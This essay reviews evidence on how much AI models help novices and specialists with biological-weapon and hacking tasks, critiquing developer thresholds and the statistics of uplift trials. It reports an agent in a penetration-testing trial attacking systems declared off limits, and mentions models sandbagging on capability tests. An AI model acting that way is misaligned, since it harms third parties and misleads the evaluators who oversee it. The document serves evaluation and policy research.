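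Even for hacking, a score alone doesn't establish whether a model has reached High. "Reasonably well-protected" and "many" are open to interpretation, and AISI's undefended networks weren't well protected, so a model could take over both without clearly reaching High. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal safety group then weighs all the evidence, decides whether the model has crossed it or asks for more tests, and sends its recommendation to the company's leaders.

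Definitions can also change. Before May 2026, CB-2 referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but it seems harder to meet, since a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing the world's best specialists.

### When a developer cannot rule out danger

OpenAI restricted work on Astra before confirming that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company "cannot rule out" that it had. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

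This way of deciding puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a similar rule. It allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, so uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough to require stronger safeguards.

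The rule suits the tests that developers have, because a low score is usually more informative than a high one. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that all the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones beat the experts on some question set. A developer whose model scores below the experts can then rule out danger. If the model beats them, the chance that it's dangerous rises only from 10% to about 16%. Once every model beats the experts, the test can't help developers distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

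Developers are increasingly in that position. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

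Developers have practical reasons to add safeguards before a trial shows that a model is dangerous. According to the METR post, good safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits for the trial's result may have to either delay the release or release the model without them. Adding safeguards early also lets the developer learn from customers which harmless questions its classifiers block.

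But a developer can't follow the rule literally. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. On that view, no finite number of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the company has to decide how much doubt it will accept.

How much evidence of danger a developer needs depends on what it would do in response. A small chance of danger may justify a classifier that inconveniences some biologists, but stopping development for a year should take more evidence. It also matters whether the developer can correct a mistake. According to the METR post, a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a hosted model if misuse is unlikely, but not for a release that nobody can reverse.

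### A statistical rule for weapons uplift

In a July 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on judgement. The study included human participants, but its main purpose was to turn the wording of company thresholds into criteria that researchers can fix in advance. These criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which steps of an attack the test covers, and how much improvement counts as "material uplift". For most weapon types, the attacks covered are those meant to harm at least 100 people.

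The 527 participants wrote attack plans under controlled conditions. One group used only a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The central rule is that a model provides material uplift if it raises at least one score by a statistically significant amount that is at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

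In these results, expert-level answers did not always mean uplift. Depending on the type of weapon, experts rated the instruction in 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans as at least expert-level, but uplift was confirmed only for radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model fell below the thresholds in a repeat of the test.

Several assumptions behind the method are open to question:

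- **Missing evidence counts in the model's favour.** With about 45 people in most groups and a strict correction for making many comparisons, the study could easily miss a real effect. Under "cannot rule out", the same unclear result would call for safeguards.
- **The model has to help in two ways.** A model that helps beginners write a plan from scratch but doesn't improve existing plans would pass, although beginners mostly need the first kind of help. Gupta and colleagues describe significant radiological uplift only for plans written from scratch, so it isn't clear how that finding satisfies their own rule.
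- **Past attacks set some of the thresholds.** A further criterion compares the experts' estimate of a plan's chance of success with the record of past plots. Attackers released a chemical in 55% of recorded chemical plots but radioactive material in only 7% of radiological ones (3 of 42). A plan with an estimated 11% chance would therefore count as reliable for one weapon and unreliable for the other. The criterion also ignores how good the plans were without the model.
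- **Specialists are left out.** Gupta and colleagues argue that including them would inflate the measured uplift, because they already have the knowledge. But a comparison group of specialists without the model would have the same knowledge, so the difference between the groups would still measure the model's contribution.

The method's great advantage is that outsiders can see these choices and argue about them, which they can't do when a company reports only that its experts weren't concerned. But it takes hundreds of participants and dozens of expert graders, so few developers could repeat it for every model.

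### Why the scores can err in either direction

A test of the model alone can make it look more dangerous than it is. Answering biology questions doesn't require lab skills or working equipment, and in the Active Site trial, novices got much less help than many experts had expected from the test scores. A real user may also ask the wrong question or misread a good answer. On a real company network, a defender may notice a 32-step attack at step five.

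The test may also have been in the model's training data. Developers collect training text from the internet, where many questions and their solutions are posted, and a model can score well by reproducing a memorized answer without having the skill. Astra got a perfect score on one exploit-writing test, but OpenAI worried about this problem and built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

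Other errors make a model look safer than it is. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) on its practice networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, which a patient attacker can exceed. Outside programmers may take months to build the tools that get the most out of a model, and by then the developer's tests are long over. A model might also score low on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. If OpenAI can't get a model to show its full ability, its policy is to assume a cautious upper estimate of that ability.

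A specialist who catches the model's mistakes and supplies the missing practical step may also get further than either would alone, and testing the model by itself won't measure this. The errors in model-only tests don't reliably cancel out, and their balance differs by subject. Biology scores leave out nearly all the physical work, while hacking scores leave out much less because the model can carry out most of an attack itself. The largest gap in the hacking tests is the lack of defenders, and AISI is now building practice networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

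## Trials with novices on biology tasks

In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND each published a trial of whether language models help people plan a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant effect. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. It gave everyone internet access and half of each group GPT-4 as well. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points out of 10 higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students.

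RAND's trial, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, was smaller. Its 36 participants worked in teams of three and produced only 12 attack plans to compare. Teams with one of the two models scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other model scored slightly higher. Some participants struggled with refusals, whereas OpenAI had given its biologists a research version of GPT-4 that refused less.

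These results were reassuring about the models of 2023, but later models know far more biology, and planning trials with them have found larger effects. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it asked groups of 8 to 10 people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. Higher scores don't mean the plans would work, though. In a similar trial with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

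Anthropic has since run such trials with specialists. Biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written exercise about reconstructing a virus when they had Claude Opus 4.5. In a 2026 trial with 33 people, reported alongside Claude Mythos Preview, specialists' plans averaged 0.64 out of 1 with models and 0.37 without them, a statistically significant difference, but no plan was fully workable. In Esvelt (2025), biologists predicted the consequences of a biological danger they hadn't studied. Those with models did slightly worse, partly because they believed false information the models had generated.

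Graders in all of these trials assessed only written work, so they could tell whether a plan looked right but not whether its author could carry it out. Two more ambitious studies appeared in February 2026, one done on a computer and one in a laboratory, and their results look very different.

### Answering biology questions on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through six sets of questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds typically did one long task each, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included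 OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true values that fits the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

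The effect varied a lot between tasks. On one programming task, people with models averaged 78% and people without them 17%. But on the longest task, about virology, the group with models scored slightly lower, at 53% against 58%. The researchers had given all participants the scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage, because nobody had to search for the key source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

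Specialists had answered four of the question sets with the internet but no models, and novices with models outscored them on three. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while virologists scored 22%. On the fourth set, about basic laboratory techniques, specialists scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%.

This comparison favours the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each of these questions and the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes. On most tasks, the scores of novices using models rose as they kept working, so extra time may explain some of their lead over the specialists.

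Novices using the models usually scored lower than the models alone. On the questions about laboratory techniques, models scored 49% by themselves, nearly twice as much as the people using them. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but checking may lead a novice to reject a correct one. The clearest exception was a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which people with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This result is somewhat suspect because a few participants found questions from the set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using the set early.

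Both groups were also badly overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. A confident mistake matters more in a laboratory than on a quiz, because it can waste weeks of work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether novices would still have the advantage when working with real equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half were in biology-related fields, so they were again fairly capable novices. They worked in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week,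 for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and 77 could use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks were to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of genetic material. The middle three were the "core" tasks, because together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The scientists who judged the results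 didn't know which group each sample came from.

Active Site gives the success rates for the separate tasks in its own summary of the trial:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
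| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. There was no significant difference (P = 0.759), though the people without models did slightly better.

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. People who had the models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, where 51 of the 64 people with models succeeded, compared with 40 of the 64 without. This suggests that the models helped, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers made several comparisons and one could have come out significant by chance.

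Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be, because the steps aren't independent. The same people appear at every step, and nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without completing the fourth. If the group with models included a few more talented people by chance, that could have put it ahead at nearly every step. The researchers' statistical analysis gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further.

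### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Nine people in the whole trial finished all three core tasks. If the models had made no difference, at least four of those nine would have been in the group with models about 76% of the time by chance (P = 0.759). The main result therefore gives no reason to think that models help novices finish, but it is also weak evidence that they don't.

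The reason is statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. A trial with 75 people in each group has a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected, and so few people finished that the trial could have distinguished only a very large improvement from chance.

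Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the result to pass the usual 5% cut-off on the trial's test. If the models had truly doubled the odds of success, about nine or ten people with models would have succeeded on average, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

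People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' chances of finishing by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. If two more people with models had finished, the count would have been six with models and five without.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks to try to get a more precise answer. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

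The trial does rule out the typical forecaster's expectation that 27% of novices with models would finish. At that rate about 21 of them would have succeeded, and only four did, a gap much too large to be due to chance. In mid-2025, then, a novice with a good laboratory, eight weeks and the best public models would very probably have failed. The trial doesn't settle whether the models somewhat improved low odds of success, which could still matter if many people tried.

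A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need more than 300 people in each group, or over 600 in all. Few organisations could run a trial that large. A developer that treats "not significant" as "safe" would also have an incentive to run small trials, because they are less likely to detect an effect.

### What a trial with ten people can show

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial with ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how they spent about three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

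On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one in the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to the model about one time in four. With one success in the internet group, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and two in the internet group. (The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the attempts it describes add up to two.) Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so neither total shows what novices can do alone.

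The Los Alamos researchers accept that the trial was too small to measure uplift and argue that studies like theirs should concentrate on how people succeed or fail. An early version of their set-up used a model that could see and speak, and it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The later model no longer did this, but some participants complained that reading its long answers slowed them down. Counting only successes would have missed both problems, although a developer cannot use a list of such problems to work out how many more novices would succeed.

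They also recommend dividing a task into stages that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. At Active Site, participants could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells successfully, so there is no data on how the others would have done. A task's difficulty also affects whether a trial can detect a model's effect. The Los Alamos task was too easy, at least with specialists helping, for a model to make much visible difference, while the full set of core tasks at Active Site was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without a model.

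### Why the screen and the laboratory gave different answers

The two large studies used much the same models, so better AI can't explain why one found a big effect and the other didn't. Part of the explanation is how the researchers counted success. In the on-screen study, by Zhang and colleagues, each question counted separately, and ten people supplied hundreds of answers. In the laboratory study, each person contributed a single yes or no to the main result, and a yes required success at all three core tasks. Zhang and colleagues could therefore detect much smaller effects.

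The results also differ more as ratios than in percentage points. Models raised accuracy in on-screen tasks by about 12 points, from 5% to 17%. In the laboratory, they raised the success rate for growing cells from 55% to 69%, a gain of about 13 points before rounding. The laboratory ratio is small mainly because many people could already grow cells without a model.

The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A biologist can often see that her cells are unhealthy before any instrument shows it, and she keeps her samples sterile out of habit. A model can describe these skills, but someone still has to acquire them. Participants in both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a movement. Professional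 scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Novices may also be bad at getting help from a model. Specialists write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and they include the details that matter. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to include. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, though that might have been the easiest way to explain a problem. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so using the models more doesn't seem to have been enough. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while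 those without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

Tacit knowledge explains the results less well than it first appears to. Growing cells was expected to depend on it most, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and the models helped most with this task. The models gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, even though part of that task is reading sequences and choosing materials, which people can do at a desk.

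### Bad advice at the desk

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. It suggests that the models themselves were often the problem in this task. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and pick a suitable method. This step needs no manual skill, so a good model ought to help with it.

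According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who ordered any materials had ordered the right ones, but only 12 assembled the DNA correctly. Many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had the right pieces and only 29 also had the right method. Clumsy laboratory work therefore explains fewer of the other 44 failures than the original figures suggested.

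So at most 29 people had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% instead of 21%. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that a model that gave better advice could have helped many more novices without teaching them any manual skill.

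Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They expect new trials could find more uplift. That seems likely for this step, but planning a whole experiment is harder. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of how well models plan this kind of DNA work, the best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol.

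Given ten attempts at each task, Astra solved 36 of the 50 at least once. A specialist might be able to pick the good plan out of ten, but a novice would have trouble. Failed plans were often nearly right but contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught with a routine check. Astra rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. So bad advice probably explains less of the problem in 2026 than in 2025, but a novice who relies on a model still has nobody to catch its mistakes.

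Some evidence from the British government suggests more uplift than the Active Site trial found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, which is better than asking graders whether a protocol looks right. It also said novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. These findings don't contradict Active Site's main result. Writing a workable protocol is only part of recreating a virus, and some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, including some without models.

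### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

The Active Site trial is unusual in that people's predictions were recorded before they saw the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without models and 27% with them.

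The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, much closer but still too high. Seventeen virologists is a small sample, and they may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. Still, people who know a task well can badly misjudge how many novices will manage it, and developers' decisions often depend on this kind of judgement.

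The result changed forecasters' views about risk only a little. Before learning it, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. This small change seems about right, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

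Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill and because some outbreaks would be accidents.

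### Trials that outlast the models they test

During the eight weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the organisers gave participants both. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39, after most of the work was done, and Opus 4.1 with only a few days left. So even the result for "mid-2025 models" mostly describes models available in June. The paper appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November, by which time developers were releasing models several generations newer.

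As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 seems to have been published. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices using models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If those forecasts are right, a repeat with 153 people would probably again find no statistically significant effect.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the question sets that developers can run on every model. Between trials, a developer could estimate a new model's uplift from its score, much as NIST's shortcut allows for weaker models. But the relationship between scores and laboratory success may not hold for long. A new model might score only slightly higher than an old one, yet novices' success rate could jump because the model no longer gives the one piece of bad advice that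 had been stopping them.

Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so once the organisers have a laboratory and participants, testing another model adds little to the cost. If evidence were needed constantly, organisers could keep recruiting and give each new model its own group of users. According to METR's post, the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials well. Even two trials a year would leave months between results, so METR proposes this schedule only for releases that developers can reverse.

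A trial's results also depend on how well its participants use the model, and people get better at this over time. People who have spent two more years using chatbots may get more out of the same model than Active Site's participants did after four hours of training. A finding that a model gives little help can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on specialists. Planning trials have included them, but there seem to be no published trials of whether models help them in the laboratory. Specialists are hard to recruit, and METR points out that success is harder to define when a team is trying to do something new. Such trials would also need closer supervision, because a team that succeeded at new dual-use work might produce something dangerous.

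## Trials with novices and technical users on hacking tasks

When RAND tested novices and technical users on hacking tasks in late 2025, the results were about as modest as those of the Active Site trial, even though hacking ought to suit language models better than laboratory work does. An attacker can paste a model's code straight into his computer, and a mistake loses him minutes instead of the week he might lose if cells died in a lab. By the following spring, an agent could do all of RAND's tasks almost by itself.

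### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out which attackers benefit from AI, particularly among non-experts. From September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 people attempt three "attack chains", each a series of questions that leads through a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use AI tools, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control groups had no AI.

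AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical users 1.4 times as fast. Almost nobody finished the harder chains in the eight hours they had, with or without AI.

Most of the differences in completion weren't statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. The trial divided people by two skill levels and two conditions, so the groups averaged only 39 people and the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. The models also refused some requests from half of the people with access to them, which probably reduced the measured effect.

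Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may be an example of skill-levelling, in which AI helps the weakest performers most and so narrows their gap with the strongest. Studies of other kinds of work have found the same pattern. The evidence for it in this trial is weak because it depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers, 18 and 5, and that difference is more uncertain than either number. Technical users may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain. The harder chains could have shown whether AI helps technical users more on difficult work, but too few people in either group finished those chains to show much.

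Another problem with the speed comparison is that it covers only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they lowered the AI group's average speed. AI might then have saved more time for novices who could have finished without it than the figure of 2.2 suggests.

### Getting started and carrying out the attack

Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would make people better at every step. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

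Whether a chatbot helps novices with the first step of an attack or with later steps matters more in longer attacks. As an invented example, suppose that without AI, 40% of novices get through the first step, and 80% of those still going get through each later step. One chatbot doubles the share who get through the first step. Another doesn't help with the first step but raises the success rate at each later step to 95%.

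| | First step | Each later step | Finish a 5-step attack | Finish a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 80% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Help with getting started | 80% | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| Help with carrying out the attack | 40% | 95% | 33% | 15% |

Both chatbots double the share of novices who finish the short attack. On the long attack, the first chatbot also doubles the share, but it stays close to zero, while the second multiplies it by about 26. Chatbots that mainly helped people get started would therefore produce roughly what RAND observed, with some gain on the easiest chain and almost none on the others. The example probably overstates the first chatbot's benefit slightly, because novices who need its help with the first step are likely to do worse on later steps than those who don't.

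Help with getting started can still do harm by increasing the number of attackers. Many people who try hacking presumably give up in the first hour, and a chatbot that keeps them going turns some of them into attackers who can manage an easy target. RAND therefore advises developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for more persistent ones. It is uncertain how much of this uplift would carry over to real crime, because a criminal who expects to be paid may persist much longer than a volunteer doing a practice exercise, and so may need less encouragement.

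### Novices with code from a model

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied the narrower question of how much further novices get with attack code written by a model. They designed eight tasks that such novices might realistically try, and experts confirmed that each step was feasible. The tasks covered five categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Most of the ten models they tested produced complete code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini produced the most ready-to-use code.

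In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and were ahead on seven of the eight tasks. Counting steps instead of only finished attacks may be one reason this result was significant when most of RAND's weren't.

A second analysis, which compared the size of the effect across the eight tasks, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen novice with the code would get further than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. So the code probably helped, but eight tasks are too few to show how well the finding would generalise to other tasks.

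Che and colleagues also found skill-levelling. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. The code may not have caused all of this improvement. If the researchers identified the weaker performers from their results without the code, the group would include some capable people who had a bad day and would have done better the next time anyway.

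### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues reported that they had repeated RAND's challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can read files, write programs and execute commands on the user's computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when processes froze.

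| | Trial, 2025–26 | Follow-up, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tool | Chatbots | Claude Code |
| What the person did | Asked for advice, applied it and dealt with errors | Gave simple instructions and dealt with frozen processes |
| Who the person was | A novice or technical user | A RAND researcher |
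| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded in eight hours | The agent solved each one in under an hour |

The model, the tool and the person's role all changed between the two studies, so the studies alone can't show how much each change contributed. Better models helped. On AISI's 32-step practice network, where each model was limited to 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8.

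The change of tool probably mattered a great deal too. A novice with a chatbot has to run each command himself, notice when it fails and copy the right part of the error message back. If he leaves out the important line, he may spend an hour following bad advice. An agent reads the whole error message and tries again within seconds. It therefore provides help at every step, which RAND's novices seem to have lacked.

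A hacking contest on a university campus gives more direct evidence that people were limiting what the models achieved. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 contestants an AI assistant for 24 hours and recorded their 2,299 messages. They also let AI agents attempt the same 17 newly written challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $96 to run.

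Tang and colleagues found that the contestants' own instructions, rather than the models' reasoning, often limited how well they did. Novices left out important details, and some asked the same question repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. The agents avoided this problem by writing their own instructions. But agents running weaker models all did badly, however well designed their software was, so better software can't fully make up for a weak model. The comparison between contestants and agents isn't exact, because the agents used only Claude models while the assistant offered several others.

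No novices took part in RAND's follow-up, which is a significant gap. Anyone could have typed the researchers' instructions, but the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise when a process had frozen. A novice might have given up on a challenge or kept waiting on a frozen process. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing and running Claude Code may still daunt some non-technical people, though chatbots can help them with that too.

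In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a danger in its own right, because a company that only partly repairs its systems after a break-in may leave a shortcut for the next attacker's agent. The second model's result is also less impressive, since its task was easier than the one RAND's participants had.

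### What a skilled person adds to an agent

A trial from November 2026 suggests that skill still matters on larger networks, even if agents need so little help. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched the participants by experience into 20 pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code, running an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other person worked without any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network.

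The researchers also ran the agent by itself, and gave points for each weakness according to how serious it was.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

People with the agent did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs, so AI can help people who already have relevant skills. If skill-levelling is real, it means only that novices gain more than skilled people do. However, the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

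Working alone, the agent found more weaknesses than the average person using it, but it never got past the outer part of the network. It kept working on one target that yielded many findings but no way further into the network. People using the agent sometimes moved it to a more promising target. When the agent concluded that there was nothing left to try, one participant told it to continue, and it later got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

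These examples are persuasive, but the comparison with the agent alone rests on a single run. Seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to get inside, so if the agent were just as likely to succeed without a person, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues would need perhaps a dozen more runs to show that the people made the difference.

The trial also found that 15 of the 20 people with the agent tested systems they had no permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The agent sometimes did this without being asked, even after clear instructions about which systems were off limits. This could damage a customer's systems in a professional test, and it might raise a criminal's chance of getting caught.

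Comparison with no AI is becoming unrealistic for skilled people. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China, and 95% had used language models for it in the past year. The trial therefore shows what AI as a whole adds to their work rather than what they would gain from one more model.

Professionals no longer reliably beat AI agents at finding security flaws. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested ten professionals and several agents on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine genuine flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. Existing agents can therefore do a good share of a specialist's work in finding flaws,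 though the study didn't test what a specialist and an agent could do together.

### Programming skill and knowledge of the task

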